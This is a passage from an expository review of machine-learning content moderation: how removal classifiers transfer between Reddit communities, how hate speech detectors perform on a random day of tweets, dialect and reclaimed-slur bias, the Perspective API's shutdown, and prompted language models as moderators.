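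If a classifier receives only the comment, the best it can learn is an average over the subreddits s in its training data:

P(remove | comment) = sum over s of P(s | comment) × P(remove | comment, s)

Suppose two subreddits get the same number of comments that only say "thank you". Moderators remove 80% of them in one subreddit and 2% in the other. The average removal rate is 41%, which is far from the actual rate in either subreddit.

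### Shared and local norms

How well a classifier works in another community depends on how many norms the two communities share. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, recorded Reddit comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months from May 2016, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to separate its removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up, and the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.71. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed comments from the others. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers agreed and read samples of comments to work out the norms.

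| Where the norm applies | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the 100 subreddits | 8 | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, abuse of moderators |
| Clusters of 3 to 43 subreddits | 21 | Bare thanks, personal anecdotes, Wikipedia links used as evidence |
| Single subreddits | 15 | High-school science in r/askscience, guesses about people's motives in r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

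A norm counted as shared if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed the comments. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lowered this threshold to 85 and also reported eight shared norms, so the count doesn't depend much on the threshold. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 subreddits in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* and found that written rules also depend on the community but have common features across the site.

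Under one of the eight shared norms, moderators in most subreddits removed "opposing political views" about Donald Trump, but which views counted as opposing depended on the subreddit. A classifier trained in a pro-Trump subreddit could therefore make exactly the wrong decisions in an anti-Trump one.

The method also relies on the kind of transfer it is supposed to help explain. The evidence comes from running classifiers on other communities' comments, rather than from posting the same comment in 100 subreddits, and the classifiers make many mistakes even in their own communities. For slurs, agreement among 96 of them is convincing. The evidence for local norms is weaker, and the researchers couldn't identify any norm in 32 of the 100 topics they examined. They also point out that a classifier can't learn a norm that nobody has broken. If no one posts spoilers in a subreddit, its classifier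 may allow them even though the moderators wouldn't.

### Learning from hateful communities

In an earlier study, *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) used whole communities as examples of what to remove. They trained simple word-based classifiers on three subreddits devoted to hostility towards Black people, fat people and women, to separate each subreddit's comments from random Reddit comments. They then tested each classifier on similar communities elsewhere and on the other two subreddits. The table shows the F1 scores.

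| Target of the hostility in training | Same subreddit | Same target, on Voat | Same target, web forum | Other two targets, on Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.32 and 0.38 |
| Fat people | 0.77 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.34 and 0.41 |
| Women | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.36 and 0.51 |

The classifiers performed almost as well on a different platform, but much worse when the hostility had a different target. They found only 22% to 41% of the comments from the other hateful subreddits, and their accuracy was 51% to 60% on data where guessing gives 50%. They had apparently learned to recognize the target much better than the hostility itself.

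The platform result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because Voat was a close copy of Reddit and its three communities had the same names as the subreddits. Reddit had recently banned two of those subreddits, so some of the writers may have been the same people. Saleem and colleagues expected more difficulty on Twitter and Facebook, where posts are shorter.

Hateful communities and support groups for their targets also use much the same vocabulary. The anti-fat subreddit and a weight-loss forum shared 13 of their 15 most typical words. Saleem and colleagues showed that a classifier could separate such pairs, with an F1 of about 0.8, but they trained it on posts from both kinds of community. They don't report how often the original classifiers would have flagged the support groups.

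### Seven experts and thirty new communities

In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried to combine moderation knowledge from several communities. They used the removals from 2016 and 2017 that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected, with 10,000 comments from each of seven source subreddits. Three are for questions or debate (r/AskReddit, r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview), and four each cover one subject (r/politics, r/science, r/Games and r/anime). They tested the system on 30 other subreddits, including r/depression and r/pokemontrades.

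The system consists of several "experts", small language models (Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-Nemo) fine-tuned to predict whether moderators would remove a comment. Seven community experts were each trained on one source subreddit, and five violation experts were each trained on one type of offence, such as incivility or low effort, across all seven subreddits. Moderators hadn't recorded which rule a comment broke, so the researchers used GPT-4o to guess the rule and sorted the rules into types themselves. In a check of 140 comments, 87% of the labels were right. The types are rather loose. For example, r/AskHistorians's ban on comments that are only jokes ended up under spam and misinformation.

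For each new comment, the system first gives every expert a weight. One method uses a classifier that guesses which source subreddit, or which type of violation, the comment most resembles. It was right 78% of the time for subreddits and 62% for types. The other method measures the average similarity s between the comment and each expert's source comments, and converts it to a weight:

weight of expert i = exp(s_i / 0.1) / sum over all experts j of exp(s_j / 0.1)

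The system then keeps the experts with the highest weights and combines their yes-or-no answers. In a weighted vote, it removes the comment if the experts voting for removal have a total weight above 0.5. In a majority vote, each chosen expert counts equally. An expert with a weight of 0.55 decides a weighted vote alone, but two others can outvote it in a majority vote of three.

| Method | F1 on the 30 unseen subreddits |
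| --- | --- |
| Best ensemble of community experts | 0.72 |
| Best ensemble of violation experts | 0.67 |
| One model trained on all seven sources | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without training examples | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, without training examples | 0.52 |
| Detoxify, a general toxicity classifier | 0.38 |

The toxicity classifier's low score is unsurprising, since a polite anecdote or a link to Wikipedia isn't toxic. *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (2023) argues more generally that moderation tools have to cover far more kinds of rules than those against toxicity.

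The best ensemble used a majority vote, and scores generally rose as more community experts were included. When all seven vote equally, the weights no longer matter, so the gain seems to come from combining several experts rather than from finding the right one. The classifier that assigned the weights did so poorly. In 73% of cases it gave a single expert enough weight to determine the result alone, most often the one from r/AskReddit, which had the lowest F1 of the seven in its own subreddit.

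Weighted voting did little better than the single pooled model. With weights from the classifier, its average F1 was 0.62 for Llama and 0.67 for Mistral, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 for the pooled models. This may be because, in the formula at the start of this section, the weights estimate P(s | comment) and the votes stand in for P(remove | comment, s), so their weighted sum approximates the same average that a pooled model learns.

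### Peak and steady performance

The averages hide large differences between subreddits. The ranges below are for weighted voting and cover both ways of assigning weights.

| Experts | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Average, weights from similarity | Average, weights from classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community, Llama | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Violation type, Llama | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
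| Community, Mistral | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Violation type, Mistral | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Community experts did best in r/Overwatch, a gaming subreddit, and worst in r/hillaryclinton. Perhaps the moderators of a candidate's subreddit in an election year removed comments for taking the wrong side, a rule that experts trained on other communities couldn't have learned. Goyal and colleagues conclude that community experts perform better at their best, while violation experts perform more consistently across communities because most communities object to the same broad kinds of behaviour.

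The steadiness may come from flagging most comments. Moderators had removed half of the test comments, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67 in every subreddit. The Llama violation experts came fairly close to doing that. With a precision of 53% to 54% and a recall of about 80%, they flagged roughly three-quarters of all comments. Flagging three-quarters at random would give an F1 of 0.60 everywhere.

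F1 also favors the community experts over GPT-4o more than accuracy does. The Llama community experts, weighted by similarity, had a precision of 63% and a recall of 73%, while GPT-4o had 82% and 38%. On balanced data, both would have an accuracy of about 65%. GPT-4o misses more violations, while the experts wrongly remove more content, an error that F1 penalizes less.

Wrongly flagged comments matter more at realistic rates of removal. If moderators would remove 5% of comments, only about 8% of those flagged by these Llama community experts would warrant removal, compared with about 19% for GPT-4o. The 5% figure is rough because it is based on *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, which counts only violations of norms that most subreddits share and leaves out comments that break just a local rule.

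Goyal and colleagues tested their best type of ensemble with 5% of comments removed, in its best and worst subreddits. With Mistral and majority voting, the AUC was 0.90 in r/Overwatch and 0.71 in r/hillaryclinton, each 0.05 above the pooled model. The ensemble therefore ranks comments better, but its macro F1 in r/Overwatch was 0.49, the same as a program that never removed anything would get. It could help sort a queue for human moderators, as the researchers recommend for the violation experts, but it shouldn't delete comments on its own.

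### Which community should a new one borrow from?

A new subreddit might do better with a classifier trained on one well-chosen community. In *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), the same research group fine-tuned small language models on each of 15 subreddits and tested them on the other 14. The table gives accuracy on three of the target subreddits, where half of the test comments were ones moderators had removed.

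| Target | Best model trained there | Best model from elsewhere | Average model from elsewhere | Best large model without training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/IAmA | 80% | 75% | 64% | 73% |
| r/askscience | 75% | 65% | 58% | 54% |
| r/movies | 85% | 80% | 69% | 80% |

Zhan and colleagues stress that the best borrowed models match or beat the large ones. But they identified the best borrowed model by testing them all on labelled comments from the target community, and a new community has no labelled comments. Someone who picked a source community at random could expect the borrowed models' average performance, which is well below that of the large models in r/IAmA and r/movies.

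The researchers also didn't find a good way to choose. They checked whether transfer worked better between subreddits with similar sizes, descriptions or rules, using 45 correlations for each. No correlations were significant for size, two were significant for descriptions, and two were significant for rules. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations in each set.

Similar moderation might be a better guide than similar topics to whether a classifier will work in another community. The best borrowed models for r/movies came from r/aww and r/nba, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues had placed in the same cluster of 43 subreddits. They had put r/askscience, the hardest of the three targets, in a cluster by itself. However, the clusters don't explain the ensembles' results. The ensembles did best on r/Overwatch, although none of the seven sources was in its cluster, and worst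 on r/hillaryclinton, although it shared a cluster with r/politics and r/anime.

The model trained on a community's own data isn't always the best one for that community. Depending on the base model, between 7 and 10 models from other communities did better on r/AskReddit than the one trained there. The models trained on r/AskReddit reached only 55% to 65% accuracy, so removals there may be hard to predict from the text.

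### Unwritten criteria

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, looked for moderators' unwritten criteria. They trained one model per subreddit on the same collection of removals. During training, they split each comment into two parts at random, and the model scored each part separately before adding the scores. As a result, it can also score a short phrase by itself, from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed).

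Some phrases that are strong signs of removal in one community wouldn't be suspicious to a moderator from somewhere else. "Tesla" scored 0.36 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/Games, where city names also scored high, apparently because the moderators were strict about staying on topic. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics because people there accused each other of being Russian spies. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" was a strong sign of removal because people use it to ask for advice about their own teams, and the rules ban separate threads about those.

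Kim and colleagues also measured how much models improve when given information about the subreddit. They tested models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits.

| Model | With the subreddit: F1 / AUC | Without it: F1 / AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, also given the written rules | 0.68 / 0.63 | not tested |

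For BERT, "with the subreddit" means a separate model for each community, and "without it" means one model trained on 60 communities together. The combined model therefore also had to handle subreddits it had no training data for, so the difference of 0.10 in AUC isn't due only to applying one standard to all communities. ChatGPT's training was the same in both columns, and adding the subreddit's name to the prompt alone raised its AUC by 0.13.

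Giving ChatGPT the written rules didn't help on average, though it did in some communities. In r/Games, its F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.70, still well below BERT's 0.85. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognises the common violations and that official rules often don't show how moderators apply the local ones. The rules may also have changed since the removals, because the team collected them from Reddit years later. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), which tracks subreddits' rules up to 2023, found that a typical subreddit had changed its type of rules once or twice.

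Written rules may be more useful to a model that has been trained to apply them. In *Asking for It*, Samory and Pamfile (2026) trained models on Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, to pick the rule from a community's full list that best fits a comment. The models also worked well with communities and rules that were new to them. Past decisions can help too, although a new community has rules but no past decisions. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieving similar earlier cases raised one model's accuracy at choosing the exact outcome by 5 to 22 points in three evaluations, but helped another model much less.

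### Removals as labels

The experiments with ensembles, borrowed models and unwritten criteria all use removals from the same ten months of 2016 and 2017, so they don't confirm each other as independent studies would. The models also learned some patterns specific to that period, such as high removal scores for "Trump" in most subreddits.

Moderators' decisions are noisy labels even for the period in which they were made. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits. About one in seven was part of a case where moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions. In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore a comment. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to block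 transgender topics. Moderators also remove entire threads, including comments that would have been acceptable elsewhere, and they never see some comments that break the rules.

The 2016–2017 collection doesn't distinguish comments removed by bots from those removed by people. If a bot removed a comment by mistake and nobody restored it within a day, the removal counts as correct. A classifier trained on such examples can learn a subreddit's word filter, which raises its score in that subreddit but doesn't help in one with a different filter. Part of the measured drop in performance between communities may come from differences in their moderation software rather than their norms.

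A classifier can overapply a norm that its community enforces. Kim and colleagues used language models to help write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", and 16 of their 60 classifiers flagged every one. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments in the data that mentioned "mod". The researchers suggest that many communities may tolerate little discussion of moderators, even when it isn't critical. But half the comments in their data had been removed. If moderators actually remove 5% of all comments, a 90% removal rate in the data corresponds by Bayes' rule to about 32% in ordinary threads, so most comments that mention a moderator could still stay up.

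## What happens when a hate speech detector meets the whole public stream?

Hate speech is even rarer in ordinary feeds than rule-breaking comments are in an ordinary subreddit. Most datasets for training and testing hate speech detectors contain a far higher proportion of it, so they are a poor guide to how often a detector would raise a false alarm in practice. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a random sample of everything people posted on Twitter in one day.

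### One day on Twitter

On 21 September 2022, about 40 million users posted roughly 375 million tweets. Tonneau and colleagues dropped retweets and sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, plus 20,000 from each of four countries where people mainly tweet in English. Three annotators read each of the 240,000 tweets, and the majority decided its label. A tweet was hateful if it attacked or threatened people because of a characteristic such as gender or race, offensive if it contained insults or swearing without such an attack, and neutral otherwise.

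On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on the sample. These included the most downloaded open models for each language, two small language models and the Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. For comparison, they ran the detectors on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a suite of hand-written test cases. Average precision was 87.2% on the test cases, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

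### How much of the drop is rarity?

Part of this drop would occur even if the detectors read every kind of text equally well. Take a detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its precision depends on p, the share of posts that are hateful:

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)]

Suppose a hate speech detector classifies 10,000 posts from a dataset in which 40% are hateful. It catches 3,200 of the 4,000 hateful posts and wrongly flags 300 of the other 6,000, so its precision is 91%. Among 10,000 random tweets, 70 are hateful. At the same error rates, the detector catches 56 and wrongly flags about 497 others, so its precision falls to 10%. To get back to 91%, it would have to flag only about one in 1,900 harmless tweets.

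Suppose people also write differently in the public stream, so recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate rises to 8%. These figures are invented, but they show the two effects separately.

| Precision | 40% hateful | 0.7% hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language as in the training data | 91% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar language | 83% | 5% |

Rarity does most of the damage here. The change in language looks minor in the first column, yet it halves precision in the second.

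Average precision also falls as hate gets rarer, so the three averages from HateDay are not directly comparable. If the scores of hateful and other posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.92 however rare hate is. But average precision falls from about 89% when 40% of posts are hateful to about 22% when 0.7% are.

Under the same assumption, an average precision of 9.4% at this rarity corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.86, so the detectors may rank tweets much better than 9.4% suggests. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. They are right for a moderator, who has to work at the real rarity of hate speech, but the three averages can't show how much worse the detectors are at recognizing hate speech in tweets than in the academic data.

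### Offensive posts, unfamiliar targets and missing context

The errors are better evidence of a problem with language. Of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest for each language or country, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Among these tweets, offensive ones outnumbered hateful ones in three languages (Arabic, English and Portuguese) and two countries (the United States and Kenya). Insults and hate share a lot of vocabulary, and insults are much more common.

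Some highly ranked neutral tweets quoted or discussed someone else's hate speech. Others were replies, and neither the detector nor the annotators had the rest of the conversation. One reply said that "illegal migrants" admit something themselves, which might be hateful in context.

Detectors also missed hate against groups that academic datasets seldom cover. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, and it was more common in the tweets than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. The best detector scored higher in languages where the targets of hate in academic datasets more closely matched those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. These correlations are suggestive at best because they cover only 12 languages and countries.

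Some of these misses may come from different definitions of hate, which would be concept shift. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but a detector trained to protect religious and ethnic groups might correctly let it through under its own definition. Results from Nigeria offer some support for this explanation. An open detector whose training labels followed partly the same definition and instructions reached 30.9% there, while Perspective reached 8.6%.

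### Gaps between languages and countries

The table shows the best detector for each sample, with the same detector's score on academic data.

| Sample | Random tweets | Academic datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 37.7% | 40.1% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 50.9% |
| German | 19.3% | 64.3% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 30.9% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 65.5% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| English | 10.1% | 58.9% |
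| Turkish | 6.5% | 31.4% |
| India | 42.9% | 61.9% |
| Nigeria | 30.9% | 65.7% |
| United States | 12.3% | 58.9% |
| Kenya | 9.1% | 31.6% |

The five European languages average 23.1% on random tweets, and the other three average 9.3%. English does badly despite having the most labelled data. The rarity of hate probably explains part of the gap in scores between India, where 1.7% of tweets are hateful, and the United States, where 0.5% are. It can't explain everything, since the Nigerian detector scores higher than the German one although hate is about three times rarer in Nigeria. The Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, so its score is very uncertain.

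Newer models haven't closed the gaps between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text, on the HateCheck cases in eleven languages. They measured how well each model ranked implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swearing, above harmless cases that resemble hate. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest model to 0.81 for both larger ones. In Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, no model exceeded 0.59.

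### What human review would cost

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public detectors make too many errors to be used for automatic removal. They also calculated how much hate moderators would catch by reading the tweets with the highest scores. If moderators read 1% of all tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. To catch over 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which in English would mean 5.1 million tweets for this one day. In Turkish, reading 10% would catch only 40% of the hate.

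At the average prevalence, moderators who read 10% of the tweets and caught 80% of the hate would find one hateful tweet in every 18 they read. That is eight times the rate from reading at random, but it is still a lot of reading. Platforms also have private models, user reports and the history of each account, so their moderators may have to read less. The results cover only text from one day on one platform.

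### African American English

False alarms affect some writers more than others. The best-documented case is African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this variety offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, they were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the training labels.

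The problem appeared across several datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers generally predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard American English. This comparison doesn't give false positive rates, because it doesn't show which flagged tweets were harmless. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) report a high false positive rate for African American English, and attribute it to biased labels and models' tendency to amplify that bias.

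In *Suum Cuique*, Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) used in-community data to look for the same bias. For each of five ethnic communities on Reddit, they trained a classifier to score how typical a comment was of that community. They reasoned that people seldom write what their own community finds unacceptable, so offensive-language detectors should give typical comments lower scores. Among the comments that three such detectors flagged, the more typical ones often did not score lower. The mismatch was largest for African Americans, and Perspective did worst on average.

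They also found that 45.5% of the tweets labeled sexist in one widely used dataset were highly typical of African American subreddits, compared with 4% to 14% for the other communities. But typical wording doesn't make a tweet harmless, since people can be sexist in any dialect. Stronger evidence comes from a small study by Khalid and colleagues, in which members of the communities disagreed with most of the labels and detector decisions.

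More recent work suggests that the bias persists in at least some models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open model, gave African American English 1.8 times the average toxicity score of standard English, and 8.8 times the score for "identity hate". These ratios compare scores, not error rates, so they would also rise if the African American English texts were in fact more toxic. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a related problem in emotion classifiers. The best models produced more false positives for anger and disgust in African American English, and fewer for joy.

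Mentioning a group can also trigger a false alarm. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they often relied on words such as "black". The services wrongly flagged 3% to 58% of the harmless texts in a dataset of long comments and 41% to 77% in a dataset of shorter texts. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Perspective had the lowest false-positive rate on the long comments, 3.3%, with a recall of 79%. If both rates held on Twitter, only about 14% of the posts it flagged would be hateful at HateDay's average prevalence.

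### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs also cause false alarms. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets in which people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles used slurs. They turned 109 of these tweets into templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be harmful if the author didn't.

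Dorn and colleagues tested the toxicity classifiers Perspective and Detoxify, along with three language models that are now several generations old. Even on posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, no model's F1 exceeded 0.24.

The rarity of harmful posts makes this failure look worse than it is. The recall figures for these 464 posts are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 posts were harmful. If so, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.06. The implied false positive rates are easier to interpret, at about 18% for Perspective, 50% for Detoxify and 60% for GPT-3.5. Detoxify's rate is probably higher than usual because the researchers chose tweets that it had rated as highly toxic.

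Newer systems also flag many harmless uses. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them designed for moderation, on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed. The table combines some of its results with those of Sabadin and colleagues.

| System | Harmless texts | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
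| Four detectors tested in 2021 | Test cases with reclaimed slurs | about 60–82% |
| Qwen3Guard, small (2025) | Test cases with reclaimed slurs | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger (2025) | All English test cases that resemble hate | 26% |
| PolyGuard (2025) | All English test cases that resemble hate | 61% |
| WildGuard | Posts with reclaimed slurs | 100% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult texts, so they would be much lower for ordinary posts. The guard models are also meant to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. WildGuard also flagged nearly all the derogatory posts, so it was apparently responding to the slur alone. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that develops competing detection methods, but their tests used public models and data.

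### Why the text may not settle the label

The annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study judged 15.5% of posts harmful if the author belonged to the group, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. A detector that receives only the text can at best learn an average over insiders and outsiders, just as a moderation classifier that doesn't receive the subreddit can at best learn an average over subreddits.

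If insiders wrote 90% of such posts in a community's own forum, about 22% of those posts would be harmful, based on the study's averages. If insiders wrote only 10% of them in a public stream, 76% would be harmful. A classifier should therefore score the same words differently in the two places.

Even if knowing who wrote a post may help a detector, a guess at the author's identity may not. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to estimate from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author was LGBTQ. They added this estimate to a detector of reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish, but the detector did no better than a standard model that used only the text, possibly because much of the information about the author came from the tweet itself.

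Even insiders often disagree about what a post means. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the three communities label the 300 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement on whether a slur was reclaimed was 0.21 for the women's slur, 0.10 for the LGBTQ one and −0.03 for the n-word. They saw no profile, conversation or replies, and some couldn't imagine certain posts as reclaimed.

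This complicates the main result of the later test by Chance and Chang. They found that the models' agreement with the majority label was between −0.10 and 0.30 on a similar scale, and lowest for the n-word. They see this as a sign that models serve Black users worst. But the annotators also agreed least about the n-word. No model can reliably match a majority label that is itself close to random, so the low agreement doesn't show how much of the problem lies with the models.

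Chance, Pattichis and colleagues compared Perspective with the annotators without using the majority label. They calculated the average difference between Perspective's score for a post and the share of annotators who wanted a moderation system to report it. For the n-word, the difference was 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider, so Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' judgments in the second case. For the women's slur, which people of all genders now use widely, the corresponding differences were 0.18 and 0.22.

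### The end of the Perspective API

Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

Perspective's closure affects much research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the tool, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They note that Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a collection of texts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the shutdown, so the team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

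Old scores can also mislead researchers who read them as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them on data in which half the texts were toxic, so they overstate the probability of toxicity in a public stream where it is rarer.

Perspective has no obvious replacement. Although its scores were poor, it beat the open detectors in every HateDay language except German. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service could also change without notice, because the company can replace the model behind the same name. Open guard models let users write their own definition of harm, so the results depend on that wording. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed the alternatives and found none with both a fixed, citable version and clear documentation of what it measures and where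 that measure stops being valid.

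## Do large language models remove the problem?

A large language model can label posts without training on labelled examples of the task. In this method, called zero-shot prompting, the developer gives the model a description of the task and the post, and the model returns a label. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes a similar use of AI in Reddit's Rules Hub, an optional tool that judges whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rules. Reddit has tested it in over 700 communities, and moderators can let it remove posts automatically.

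### The arguments on each side

A prompted model has not been fitted to one forum's posts, so there is no reason to expect it to use the same shortcuts as a classifier trained there, such as treating "DS" as a sign of a parent. Its training data also comes from many communities, probably including some where "DS" means something else. And a prompt can supply context that an ordinary classifier lacks, such as the name of the subreddit, its rules and the expected readers.

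However, a prompted model's general training gives it a default interpretation of any text, which a few lines of instructions may not override. A prompt also can't include norms that nobody has written down, and Kim and colleagues found many such norms in past removals.

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give examples of such a default reading. They asked models to tell comments in the top 5% by upvotes from comments in the bottom 70%, in 15 subreddits, and then read 150 of GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o often rejected short, witty or casually profane comments that the community had upvoted. In gaming subreddits it treated inside jokes as irrelevant. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of subreddits like r/AskHistorians. Unlike a classifier trained in one forum, which carries over that forum's habits when used elsewhere, GPT-4o seems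 to have applied one general standard for a good comment everywhere.

### Why published comparisons disagree

How a large language model compares with another classifier depends largely on whether that classifier was trained on the target community's own labels. These are some of the same study's results for models that saw only the comment.

| Model | What it learned the task from | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
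| GPT-5-mini | Nothing (prompt only) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | Nothing (prompt only) | 0.58 |
| DialogRPT | Comment scores from Reddit in general | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Comments from the 15 subreddits | 0.65 |
| ModernBERT | Comments from the subreddit in question | 0.74 |

GPT-4o performs about as well as DialogRPT, which was trained on Reddit in general, and worse than the ModernBERT models trained on the subreddits themselves. The choice of comparison model therefore determines whether prompting appears to work as well as training or much worse.

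Comparing AUCs exaggerates the gap between ModernBERT and GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave yes-or-no answers, so its AUC is the average of its accuracies on the two classes, here 58%. ModernBERT produces graded scores, which give a higher AUC. If its scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC of 0.74 corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%, which narrows the gap from 16 points to about 10.

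Changing the metric or prevalence can reverse a ranking, as it did for GPT-4o and the trained community experts on 30 unseen subreddits. The age of the models also matters. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested language models on 95 subreddits, giving them each subreddit's rules, but those models are now several generations old.

### Hate speech datasets a model has not seen

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined prompting with training through instruction tuning, which trains a language model on many tasks, each phrased as a request with its correct answer. They converted 36 English hate speech datasets into about 650,000 examples and trained a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 on them to create HIPPO. To test the approach on unfamiliar data, they trained nine more versions, each without one of the nine test datasets.

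The table shows macro F1 on the five tasks where the only label is whether a text is abusive, followed by the average over all 17 tasks.

| Task | Qwen3, prompt only | HIPPO without this dataset | HIPPO with this dataset | GPT-5-mini, prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Hate or offence (HASOC19) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
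| Hate against women or immigrants (HatEval19) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Offensive language (OffensEval20) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Training on other datasets helped on average but lowered the score on six of the 17 tasks. GPT-5-mini, with no training on any of them, did about as well as HIPPO did on datasets it wasn't trained on.

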